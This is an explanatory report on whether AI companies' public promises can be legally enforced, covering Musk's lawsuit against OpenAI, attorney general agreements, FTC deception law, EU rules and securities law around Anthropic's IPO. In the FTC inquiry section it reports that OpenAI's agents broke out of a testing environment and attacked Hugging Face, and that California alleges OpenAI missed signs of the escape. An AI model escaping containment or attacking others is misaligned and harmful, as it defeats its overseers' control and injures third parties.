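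OpenAI also argued that Musk had no right to sue. Until 1964 only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California, but the state's supreme court then extended the right to people with a special interest in the trust. In 2005 a California appeal court allowed a donor to sue the UCLA Foundation over a professorship that the university had not filled with a qualified person. Gonzalez Rogers relied on that case to let Musk proceed. He had donated through intermediaries that legally owned the money once he had paid them, but she held that he could still sue because ruling otherwise would make many charitable trusts harder to enforce.

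The evidence about what the founders understood was mixed. In November 2017, after he and Altman had reassured Musk, Brockman wrote in his private notes that he did not want to say they were committed to the nonprofit. He added that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie", referring to a type of for-profit company with a social purpose. Under California law, a promise that the speaker does not intend to keep can be a fraudulent statement of fact, so Gonzalez Rogers also let the fraud claim proceed, although the jury did not decide it. In 2018 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans, and could not imagine that they had funded an open project so that it could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back". But Musk himself had proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla "as its cash cow", which makes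 it harder to believe that he donated on condition that OpenAI stay noncommercial.

### What the jury decided

After a three-week trial, a nine-member jury in Oakland, California, took less than two hours on 18 May 2026 to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Their verdict was advisory, leaving the decision to Judge Gonzalez Rogers, who accepted it the same day and said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it. She dismissed the claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment as untimely, along with the claim that Microsoft had assisted the breach.

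Musk had three years to sue for breach of trust and two for unjust enrichment, from when he discovered, or should have discovered, the wrong. He filed in August 2024, so the cut-off dates for his claims against OpenAI were August 2021 and August 2022. OpenAI could show that Altman had sent him draft terms for a for-profit subsidiary in August 2018 and a draft of the public announcement in March 2019. In September 2020, Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

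Musk replied that OpenAI had changed gradually. Altman had told him that investors in the subsidiary "should never expect a profit", but Gonzalez Rogers had found no evidence that Altman gave him the details of the cap on their returns or told him that the nonprofit had transferred "substantially all" of its assets. Musk said he understood the full extent of the change only in 2023, when Microsoft invested another $10 billion. The jury's answer suggests that someone who waits until a company has plainly abandoned a promise may miss the deadline to sue. But if the company moves away from the promise in small steps, an early lawsuit may look premature.

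William Savitt, OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, called the verdict "substantive". It ends Musk's claims unless he wins an appeal. But the jury did not find that OpenAI had kept its promises, or that Musk's gifts had come without conditions. Steven Molo, Musk's lead lawyer, pointed out that the jury made no finding on breach of charitable trust.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the judge suggested this would be difficult, because the date when Musk should have known was a question of fact, and appeal courts rarely disturb such findings. In late July, International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) still described this appeal as one Musk had vowed to bring. It reported that an appeal had been filed in a separate trade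 secrets case between his company xAI and OpenAI.

### What the attorneys general obtained

Murray and Andhov (2026), in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, concluded that the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce nonprofits' duties. State attorneys general are in a stronger position because supervising charities is part of their job, so they do not have to show that they gave money or relied on an email. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who for OpenAI are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, gives its attorney general ten years to sue over a charitable trust, compared with the three years Musk had.

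Both offices reviewed OpenAI's plan to free its business from the nonprofit's control. On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Musk's lawyers called this change "cosmetic", according to Law360's *Some OpenAI Defenses Nixed In 'Over-Litigated' Musk Suit*. On 15 May, in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI told California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that a group of nonprofits and labour leaders had misunderstood its charitable focus. That October, OpenAI made commitments to both states, which in return did not object to a revised plan that turned its business into a public benefit corporation.

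The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and Delaware's list of conditions turned some of OpenAI's earlier assurances into formal commitments but left others out.

| Earlier assurance | Undertaking of October 2025 | What OpenAI can still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The nonprofit will stay in control (May 2025) | The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them | The nonprofit's board may give up the shares that carry this power |
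| AGI should benefit all of humanity | The company has the same mission as the nonprofit | Change the company's mission with the nonprofit's approval, after 21 days' notice to California |
| The Charter (2018) | The company must publish the Charter, which describes the principles it will use | Perhaps revise the Charter, since neither state's terms mention amendments |
| The mission comes before investors' returns (2019) | On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and a nonprofit committee can halt a release | Take investors' interests into account in other decisions |
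| OpenAI will seek to open source its technology (2015) | None | Keep its models closed |
| Investors' returns have a cap (2019) | None | Pay investors without a cap |

The regulators consented to the removal of the caps, as the journalist Garrison Lovely reported at the time in his newsletter, Obsolete. Some of the undertakings that the memorandum does include are vague. For example, OpenAI promises "robust" governance guidelines and says it will continue to take measures to reduce risks to teenagers.

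Even so, the memorandum has most of what Musk's emails lacked. It has numbered terms and names both parties, each of which gives something in exchange. OpenAI's deputy general counsel signed it and confirmed that he had authority to bind the company. OpenAI cannot end it without California's written consent, and disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court.

Only the attorney general and OpenAI are parties to the memorandum, so a user, an employee or a donor probably could not enforce it. It also sets no penalty for a breach. If OpenAI gave notice that it wanted to change its mission, Bonta or his successor would have 21 days to examine the plan and could use outside experts at the nonprofit's expense. He would have no automatic veto, so he would have to go to court or persuade OpenAI to change course. Delaware also receives advance notice of significant changes in governance, and its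 attorney general, Kathy Jennings, can use her general powers over charities. Either office could decide not to act, and the public could then do little except complain or vote.

CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that critics considered the agreement full of holes. It is weak partly because much of it depends on the nonprofit board's willingness to oppose the company. In November 2023 that board dismissed Altman, but he was back within five days after pressure from staff and Microsoft, and most of the directors who had removed him left. The nonprofit now owns about 26% of the company. The two boards can still share most of their members, because California required only two of the nonprofit's directors to be off the company's board within a year of the restructuring. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their duty to the mission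 from the company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

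## When does a broken public promise count as deceiving consumers?

Under US consumer law, a broken public promise counts as deception if it was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their choices. California and Delaware had special authority over OpenAI because it began as a charity, but consumer law covers almost every company that sells an AI product, and regulators can enforce it without proving that a contract or trust exists. The law works well for promises about a product but is harder to apply to promises about what a company does inside its own laboratories.

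### The federal test

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, explained how it identifies deception in a 1983 policy statement, and courts have largely followed it. The agency has to show three things:

1. A company said something, left something out or did something that was likely to mislead consumers.
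2. Consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances would have understood it in the misleading way. If the company was addressing a particular group, such as teenagers, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would have understood it.
3. The point was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what consumers bought or how they used it.

The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to mislead. It also does not have to show that the company deceived any particular consumer, as the media advocacy group Free Press (2026) noted in comments to the agency.

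The FTC applies this test to all kinds of advertising claims and has often used it against companies that broke privacy promises. Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, told users that it would delete their photos and videos if they deactivated their accounts. The FTC alleged that the company kept the files indefinitely and used some customers' photos to develop face recognition technology. A 2021 settlement required Everalbum to delete the files and the face recognition models it had built from users' photos.

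In January 2024, staff in the FTC's technology office applied the same reasoning to companies that sell access to AI models. They wrote in a blog post that these companies must keep their commitments to customers however and wherever they made them, including in promotional material and on online marketplaces. A staff post does not bind the agency, and this one was about customers' data, not model safety. But the three-part test also depends less on the form of a promise than on whether customers were likely to see it and believe it.

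### The argument that the White House commitments are enforceable

In July 2023, seven AI companies made voluntary commitments at the White House on managing AI risks. Advocacy groups and some members of Congress responded by calling for enforceable rules. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary* (2023), a blog post from the law firm Kelley Drye, argued that the FTC could already enforce the commitments.

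The post begins with the event where senior officials from each company publicly affirmed the commitments. Many were vague, but some were specific enough to act on at once, such as the promises to test models internally and externally and to tell users about their capabilities and limitations. At least some of the companies later repeated or explained the commitments on their own websites. The FTC can act against a company that breaks a promise made to consumers in any medium, including a promise to follow voluntary principles. Hedged wording does not necessarily protect the company, because the FTC considers the overall impression a statement conveys to an ordinary consumer, "not to a contracts lawyer".

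The post's main precedents are the cases the FTC brought over Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two schemes for transferring Europeans' personal data to the United States. Joining was voluntary, but a company that falsely claimed to comply could face an FTC complaint, which supports the general point that a voluntary promise can have legal consequences. However, many of these cases were easy to prove because the company claimed membership on its website and the government's list showed that it was not a member. There is no such list for checking whether a company has "prioritised" research on the risks of AI. Kelley Drye also acknowledged that most of the FTC's privacy cases ended in settlements, so judges have rarely tested the agency's reasoning.

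### Did the company make the promise to consumers?

The seven companies made their commitments to a president, in front of reporters. If they had stopped there, they could have argued that they were addressing the government and not their customers. Publishing the commitments on their own websites, where customers could read them, weakened that argument. The FTC also interprets "consumer" broadly. Its case against Air AI, described in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026), concerned claims made to entrepreneurs and small businesses.

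If Larkfield AI, the fictional developer from earlier sections, printed "Outside testers get 21 days with every model before release" on its subscription page, the FTC would have little trouble showing that this was a statement to consumers. If Larkfield's chief executive said the same thing only to a Senate committee, the agency would have to show how the statement was likely to reach customers. It could do so with evidence that Larkfield's sales team quoted her testimony to buyers.

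### Would it have affected a purchase?

Materiality is harder to show for many safety promises. A parent choosing a chatbot for a child might well consider a claim that experts had tested it with teenagers. But a promise to pause the training of a future model gives customers no information about the product they are buying, and most of the people it protects may never buy anything from the company.

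A claim can still be material even if it doesn't affect how a product works. The FTC polices "Made in USA" labels, for example, though where a shirt is sewn doesn't change how it fits. The agency also often presumes that express claims are material, as the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) acknowledged in comments otherwise critical of the FTC. A company can try to rebut the presumption, for instance with survey evidence that its customers choose on price and quality. That argument would be awkward if its own marketing had presented safety as the reason to choose it over its rivals.

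### Was it false, or did the company change its mind?

Larkfield's sentence about outside testers could have been misleading from the start or become so later. If Larkfield had never arranged any testing, the sentence was false on the day it went up. If Larkfield gave testers their 21 days for a year and then launched a model on day 12 without changing the page, the sentence became false at that launch. Anyone who subscribed after that could complain of it, even if Larkfield had been sincere at the start.

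A change is much harder to attack if the company announces it openly. If Larkfield announces in March that the period will be 7 days and corrects the page, it has told someone who subscribes in April nothing false. A customer who paid for a full year in January has a better complaint. The FTC brought a similar case against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme and had promised not to rent out customers' personal information. The FTC alleged that Gateway rented it out anyway, then rewrote its privacy policy and applied the new version to people who had given their details under the old one. In a 2004 settlement, Gateway agreed to stop and to give up the $4,608 it had earned.

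Gateway's customers could not take back the information they had handed over, but Larkfield could offer its January subscribers a refund, which would leave the FTC with a weak case. So Section 5 does little to stop a company from abandoning a safety promise if it tells customers clearly and treats existing ones fairly.

### What the FTC can order, and why nobody else can use the Act

The FTC's basic remedy is an order to stop the deceptive practice. The company usually agrees to the order in a settlement, and the order often stays in force for 20 years. Orders in recent AI cases, most of which DiResta reviewed, also contain other terms.

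| Company | What the FTC alleged | What the settlement or order requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everalbum | Kept photos it had promised to delete | Deletion of the photos and of models built from users' photos |
| Workado | Overstated the accuracy of a tool for detecting AI-written text | No false, misleading or unsupported claims |
| Three sellers of "Active Listening" advertising | Claimed to target advertisements using people's conversations, but resold email lists | Payments of $880,000, $25,000 and $25,000, and no further misstatements |
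| Air AI | Made unsupported claims about earnings and false ones about refunds | A ban on selling business opportunities and an $18 million judgment |

None of these cases concerned a promise about the safety of frontier models. The large judgment against Air AI came in a case where the FTC had accused the company of breaking specific rules on telemarketing and business opportunities, which carry monetary remedies. The agency generally cannot fine a company for a first ordinary breach of Section 5. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court also ended the FTC's usual method of recovering consumers' money. The agency can still seek refunds for dishonest or fraudulent conduct, but usually only after obtaining a final order in its own proceedings.

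A second offence can cost far more, because breaking an FTC order carries a civil penalty of more than $50,000 per violation. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle claims that it had violated a 2012 order about its privacy promises. An AI company that settled a first case over a safety promise would therefore have a much stronger reason to be careful about its later public statements. The FTC might also require it to run a safety programme and hire an outside assessor, as it often does in privacy cases. But the usual order requires a company to stop misrepresenting what it does, which it can do by withdrawing the promise.

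The current FTC looks for a false statement by the company itself. In December 2025 it set aside its earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing service whose customers could have used it to produce fake reviews. As DiResta explained, the agency concluded that possible misuse by customers did not violate Section 5. That approach still allows cases about broken promises, which are based on the company's own words.

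Private parties cannot sue under the FTC Act. Congress gave enforcement to the agency alone, and federal appeals courts held in the 1970s that customers and competitors had no implied right to bring their own cases. One reason was that "unfair or deceptive" is a broad phrase, and Congress expected a specialist agency to apply it with some consistency. Customers can often sue under state consumer laws instead, but these also have limits. In California, a private claimant must have lost money or property because of the deception, so someone who never bought anything has no claim.

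State attorneys general do not have that problem. Kelley Drye described their powers as virtually identical to the FTC's, and in some respects they are stronger. California, for example, can seek up to $2,500 for each violation of its unfair competition law without first obtaining an order.

### The free speech objection

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits all such cases because it protects even false statements in many settings. It gives less protection to commercial speech, most commonly advertising, and governments may punish misleading advertising. A chief executive's essay about the future of AI is not obviously an advertisement, even if it helps sell subscriptions.

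The best-known dispute about this boundary involved Nike. In the 1990s, critics accused the company of tolerating abusive conditions in the Asian factories that made its shoes. Nike denied this in press releases and in letters to newspapers, university presidents and athletics directors. Marc Kasky, a Californian activist, sued in 1998, claiming that the denials were false. In 2002 the Supreme Court of California ruled four to three that the denials were commercial speech. The majority reasoned that a business was making factual claims about its own operations to buyers or people who might influence them.

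The US Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, as *Nike v. Kasky*, but dismissed it in June 2003 without deciding the question. Nike then settled by paying $1.5 million to a group that monitors factories. No court decided whether Nike's denials were true.

The Californian test would separate an AI company's public positions from its claims of fact. Amodei's argument that governments should be able to block dangerous models is political speech, even if customers like him for it. Anthropic's claim to be paying for all the grid upgrades its data centres need is a factual claim about its own operations, so it resembles Nike's letters. The promise of 21 days' outside testing would probably also count as commercial speech if Larkfield used it to win customers.

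Justice Stephen Breyer, who wanted the Supreme Court to decide the case, worried that companies would say less about matters of public concern if any mistake could lead to a lawsuit. The worry applies to AI safety too, since outsiders depend heavily on what developers choose to publish. It is a stronger objection to lawsuits by people like Kasky, who claimed no loss of his own, than to cases brought by a public agency. California voters ended such private lawsuits in 2004, but the state supreme court's ruling on commercial speech still binds the state's lower courts.

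### Promises inferred from marketing

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a much broader way to identify promises. Its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) addresses how the deception rule applies to companies that market AI systems. President Trump had directed the agency by executive order to explain how the rule applies when state laws lead developers to alter their models' output.

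According to Inside Privacy (2026), a law firm's blog, the FTC's theory is that AI companies have promised, explicitly and implicitly, to provide accurate, objective and useful answers. A company would then deceive its customers if it secretly designed a system to pursue some other aim, such as an ideological one. Honest errors would generally not count. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) reports that the agency supported the theory with quotations from the companies' own marketing. The agency also reasoned that people expect AI to try to solve problems and find information because that is what they use it for.

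ICLE replied that the companies' statements contain no such promise. OpenAI has said that accuracy "will never reach 100%". Anthropic's consumer terms warn that outputs "may contain material inaccuracies even if they appear accurate", and Google tells users not to rely on its Gemini chatbot for medical, legal or financial advice. The closest thing ICLE found to a general promise of accuracy was the description of xAI's chatbot Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion for unfiltered answers", which ICLE thought a court might treat as puffery.

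ICLE's reply is persuasive against any claim that the companies promised perfect answers, but it answers the FTC less fully, because the agency was mainly concerned with deliberate distortion. A warning that a chatbot makes mistakes does not tell users that someone has designed it to mislead them. Most of ICLE's quotations also come from terms of service, and the FTC says a company cannot correct a false impression by burying a disclosure there. But the agency still needs evidence that customers believed they had been promised neutrality, and ICLE found no claim of neutrality in the companies' policies.

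Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three digital rights groups, objected that there is no neutral version of a chatbot for the FTC to protect, because developers have to make choices about values when they turn a raw language model into a useful product. They compared the proposal to a rule that would let officials punish a newspaper for breaking a promise to report the truth. But they accepted that the FTC has authority over AI companies' security and marketing claims, which would include most safety promises to customers.

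If courts accepted the FTC's method, a future commission could apply it to safety. A company that constantly described itself as careful might then have implicitly promised to test its products properly, even if it had avoided specific commitments. For now the theory has little legal weight. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) notes that a policy statement is normally the least binding form of agency guidance, and DiResta still described this one as a proposal on 19 August.

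### The inquiry that the FTC confirmed in September 2026

On 30 September 2026, an FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over dangers their technology may pose to consumers, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). The spokesperson declined to comment further, so other details of the investigation's scope come from unnamed sources. One of them said the FTC would examine both unfair and deceptive practices and would probably consider harm from AI systems that had escaped their developers' control, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*.

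In the latest reported step, on 14 October, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, cited a source who said each demand ran to more than 50 pages and the agency planned to make top executives testify. The FTC asked for marketing materials and documents about security incidents and safeguards. The marketing could matter a great deal because a deception case has to start from something the companies told customers or failed to tell them.

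The FTC could also bring a case against a company that had made no promise. A practice is unfair under Section 5 if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An unfairness case over that attack would depend on the harm to consumers, not on what OpenAI had said beforehand.

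On the day the FTC sent its demands, eight states sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that it had misled users about the adequacy of its safety testing, as Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures* reported. Florida had sued both OpenAI and Altman personally in June, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. In response to the eight states, OpenAI said it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them.

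California's lawsuit of 16 November goes further into OpenAI's internal conduct. In *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, when it had broken its own internal policies and missed signs that its agents had escaped. He is suing under the same unfair competition law that Kasky used against Nike. He also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, which does not require a broken promise. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

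The courts have yet to rule on these allegations. The eight states' deception theory is more conventional, because a parent may choose a chatbot because of claims about safety testing. California has to connect customers with assurances about experiments that they never saw. If California succeeds, public statements about how a company trains its models will carry more legal risk than they have so far.

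### The European rule on codes of conduct

European Union law explicitly covers some broken voluntary commitments. Under Article 6(2)(b) of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005/29/EC), a company can mislead consumers by breaking a commitment in a code of conduct that it has undertaken to follow. The commitment must be "firm" and "capable of being verified", not aspirational, and the company must have indicated in its dealings with consumers that the code binds it. The breach must also be likely to make an average consumer take a decision, such as a purchase, that they would not otherwise have taken.

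Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote on the company's website that its "first commitment is to build AI in service of humanity", in a passage quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Despite the word "commitment", the sentence would almost certainly fail the European test. It names no action or deadline, and OpenAI could describe nearly any product as serving humanity, so an authority would not know what evidence to ask for.

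Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on more capable ones does much better. It is firm because it states what the company will do and for how long. It can also be verified, since an inspector with access to Anthropic's records could compare the date the model was ready with the date researchers began using it. The public cannot see those records, but the directive requires only that someone could check. People might still disagree about when a model counts as new, or which research the promise covers.

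Even so, Anthropic's promise may fall outside Article 6(2)(b). The directive defines a code of conduct as an agreement or set of rules for "traders who undertake to be bound" by it, which fits a shared industry code better than one company's promise. The article also applies only if Anthropic presents the promise to consumers as binding. An authority could instead try the directive's general ban on misleading statements, but under either rule it would have to show an effect on consumers' decisions, and few people are likely to choose a chatbot because of a 14-day research delay.

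The EU is stricter about environmental promises. Under a 2024 amendment, due to apply from 27 September 2026, a company that advertises its future environmental performance needs a detailed public plan with measurable targets and regular checks by an independent expert. The directive has no equivalent for AI safety, but it gives individual customers more than the FTC Act does. Since 2022, member states have had to provide consumers harmed by unfair practices with remedies such as compensation and, where relevant, a price reduction or an end to the contract. If several developers put the 14-day wait into a shared code and advertised it to subscribers, a customer who could show that the promise had influenced the purchase might be able to cancel if the developer broke it.

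## What changes when investors rely on what a CEO says?

When investors rely on a chief executive's false statement, she and her company may have to compensate them, even if the statement was a post of a few words. Safety statements are more likely to matter to investors than to customers. A shareholder in the fictional developer Larkfield AI has reason to care whether the company paused training its next model, because a pause delays revenue and an accident could wipe out the investment. But American securities law mainly deals with whether statements are true, and it gives investors almost no way to make a company keep a promise.

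### What an investor has to prove

Rule 10b-5, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 1942, bans deception in connection with buying or selling any security. It therefore covers posts and interviews as well as official filings, and private companies as well as listed ones. Both the SEC and investors can sue under it. An investor has to prove six elements: a material misstatement or misleading omission, a guilty state of mind, a connection with a purchase or sale, reliance, a financial loss, and a causal link between the misstatement and the loss.

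Suppose Larkfield has sold shares to the public, and its chief executive tells a conference, "When a safeguard failed in March, we stopped training for 30 days." Training never stopped, so her statement is false. It is material if a reasonable investor would think it significantly changed the overall picture of the company. Saying nothing would have been safer, because the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that pure silence does not violate SEC Rule 10b-5(b)'s ban on misleading statements. Leaving out a fact can still violate the rule if it makes something else the company said misleading.

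The investor must then show that the CEO knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. If the CEO was honestly repeating what a manager had told her, the claim probably fails. Under a 1995 statute, the investor's complaint must also set out facts that make dishonesty at least as convincing an explanation as any innocent one, usually before the investor has seen any internal documents. If the claim concerns events inside a laboratory, the investor may need to find a whistleblower.

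Only people who bought or sold shares can sue, so someone who kept their shares because of the speech has no claim. Buyers can sometimes sue without proving that they heard the speech, because the Supreme Court in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) allowed courts to presume reliance when shares trade in an efficient market, where the price reflects public statements. The presumption does not help the early backers of a private company, who normally have to show that they personally relied on what the company told them.

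Finally, the investor needs a loss that the false statement caused. If Larkfield's shares fall from $50 to $40 on the day a newspaper reports that training never stopped, the investor has good evidence of this. If Larkfield also announced poor sales that morning, expert witnesses will argue over how much of the $10 drop each piece of news caused. If the shares don't fall at all, the investor has nothing to recover.

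### Values, opinions and forecasts

In shareholder lawsuits, courts treat much of what companies publish about their values as puffery. Hewlett-Packard promoted its ethics code after a scandal. In 2010 its chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned after an investigation found that he had broken the code. Shareholders sued, arguing that the code had misled them. The federal appeals court for the western states ruled against them in 2017 because the code was aspirational, meaning that it described how staff should behave and did not claim that everyone did. The judges also worried that a ruling for the shareholders could turn any corporate wrongdoing into securities fraud.

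BP's shareholders could point to more specific statements after the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 workers. They alleged that BP had promoted a new safety system without making clear that it did not cover contractor-owned rigs such as Deepwater Horizon. A federal judge in Texas let part of their case proceed. But in *Ludlow v. BP* (2015), an appeals court refused to let people who had bought shares before the spill sue as a class on the theory that BP had hidden the risk of a disaster. Some of them might have bought even if they had known the true risk, so the court could not assume that they had all suffered the same loss. Investors suing an AI company after an accident would probably face the same objection.

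Opinions get more protection than facts. *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015) concerned a pharmacy company that said it believed its contracts were lawful, before the federal government accused it of taking kickbacks. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But an opinion can still create liability in three situations:

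- The speaker does not actually hold it.
- It contains a false fact, as when a company says it believes its televisions are the sharpest because it uses a technology that it does not in fact use.
- It omits facts about the speaker's knowledge or enquiries that conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. The court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer.

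*Omnicare* was about a registration statement, but several appeals courts have applied it to Rule 10b-5. If Larkfield's chief executive says "We believe our safeguards are adequate" and an accident follows, the accident does not make her statement false. Her legal risk is much greater if nobody had tested the safeguards when she spoke, or if her head of safety had written to her the day before to say that they did not work.

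Promises and forecasts are forward-looking statements, which describe plans or expected results. "We will pause if our safeguards fail" is forward-looking, but "We paused in March" is not, because it is about the past. The 1995 statute gives listed companies a safe harbour against private lawsuits over many forward-looking statements. A company can qualify by labelling the statement as forward-looking and adding meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Even without warnings, the investor must prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false, and recklessness is not enough.

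Congress excluded initial public offerings (IPOs), in which a company first sells shares to the public, from the safe harbour. Buyers in an IPO have no record of public reports to compare with the company's forecasts, and the company has a strong motive to exaggerate. Even without the safe harbour, courts can still find that prominent warnings made a forecast harmless. In the UK, rules in force since January 2026 protect some forward-looking statements in the prospectus for a first listing, unless the company knew they were false or was reckless about whether they were true.

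The easiest cases concern what a product already does. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder and former chief executive of Nate, a private company with a shopping app. They alleged that he had raised more than $40 million by telling investors that the app used AI to complete online purchases, when contractors in the Philippines and elsewhere were completing them by hand. If the allegation is true, he could not defend the claim as an opinion or a forecast.

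### Musk's posts about Tesla and Twitter

On 7 August 2018, during trading hours, Elon Musk wrote on Twitter: "Am considering taking Tesla private at $420. Funding secured." Tesla's shares closed about 11% higher that day. Musk had discussed a buyout with Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, but the SEC sued him that September, alleging that he had never agreed a price or any other key term with a source of funding.

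Musk settled within days, without admitting or denying the allegations. He and Tesla each paid $20 million, and he stepped down as chairman for at least three years. He also had to get approval before publishing anything that could be material to Tesla's shareholders. In February 2019 he wrote without approval that Tesla would make around 500,000 cars that year, and the SEC asked a court to hold him in contempt. The two sides then agreed that an experienced securities lawyer must approve in advance his statements on a list of topics, including production numbers, finances and mergers. Musk later argued that this violated his right to free speech. A federal appeals court rejected the argument in 2023, partly because he had agreed to the restriction, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024.

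Investors who had traded Tesla shares after the post brought their own lawsuit in San Francisco. Judge Edward Chen ruled before the trial that "funding secured" was untrue and that Musk had been at least reckless in writing it. The jury still found for Musk in February 2023, after deliberating for less than two hours.

The results are compatible because the investors had to prove more than the SEC did. Musk settled with the SEC, so it did not have to prove anything, and even at trial it would not have had to show reliance or loss. The investors still had to persuade jurors that the false part of the post had mattered and had caused their losses. Musk's lawyer conceded that the words were badly chosen, but argued that Musk really was considering a buyout and believed he could get the money. The jurors did not have to say which element they found missing.

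Musk fared worse in a lawsuit over his purchase of Twitter. In April 2022 he agreed to buy the company for $54.20 a share. In May he wrote that the deal was "temporarily on hold" while he waited for details about fake accounts, and the shares fell. He paid the full price in October, and people who had sold for less in the meantime sued him. In March 2026 a San Francisco jury found that two of his posts had misled investors, but it cleared him over a remark on a podcast and rejected the claim of a wider scheme. His lawyers said he would appeal. The Twitter investors had a more tangible loss than the Tesla investors because they had sold for less than the price in a signed agreement. Musk's post also described the current state of a deal, and his agreement with Twitter gave him no right to put it on hold.

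### Selling shares to the public for the first time

Even true statements by a chief executive can cause legal problems for a company preparing an IPO. Under the Securities Act of 1933, the company generally may not offer shares to the public before it publicly files its registration statement. The SEC interprets "offer" to include publicity that stirs up interest in the shares. After filing, the company may market the shares, but written offers must meet the rules for a prospectus. If the company breaks these rules, the SEC can delay the sale and buyers may be able to demand their money back.

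Anthropic's notices are examples of how little a company says at these stages. On 1 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced in two short paragraphs that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, and gave no price or number of shares. When it filed publicly on 26 October, Anthropic (2026) published a second notice that added the ticker symbol and details of where to get a prospectus, but stressed that the notice was not an offer.

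The rules usually let a company keep publishing the kind of factual business information it regularly gives its customers. Amodei published his first essay on pacing the frontier after the confidential draft and before the public filing. An essay about AI policy that does not mention the shares is very different from a sales pitch, though a company's lawyers would normally want to read it first. In 2004, *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company's IPO. Google denied that the interview broke the rules, but it attached the text to its registration statement and warned that it might have to buy back shares if a court disagreed.

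Google accepted stricter liability for its founders' statements when it attached the interview to its registration statement. Section 11 of the Securities Act lets people who bought shares issued under a registration statement sue over material falsehoods in it without proving that anyone intended to deceive them. They can also sue the directors and the banks that sold the shares, who can escape liability by proving they investigated with reasonable care.

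| | SEC case under Rule 10b-5 | Investors' case under Rule 10b-5 | Investors' case under Section 11 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statements covered | Any form, including posts | Any form, including posts | The registration statement |
| Intent or recklessness | Required | Required | Not required against the company |
| Reliance | Not required | Required, but often presumed | Usually not required |
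| Loss | Not required | Investors must prove that the falsehood caused it | The company can reduce damages by proving other causes |
| Usual outcome | Penalties and orders | Damages | Damages, limited by the offer price |

A chief executive's promise is therefore most dangerous to the company when it appears in the registration statement.

### What Anthropic put in its prospectus

Anthropic amended its S-1 on 2 November, but the new version still had no price or trading date, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Leaves Valuation Undecided Ahead of Nasdaq Listing* (2026). On 10 November the company set a range of $70 to $78 a share, ABC News' *Anthropic seeks $70 to $78 a share in new IPO filing* (2026) reported. It sold the shares at $83, and they began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. Anthropic and its selling shareholders raised $81.3 billion, a record, according to CBS News'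 *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

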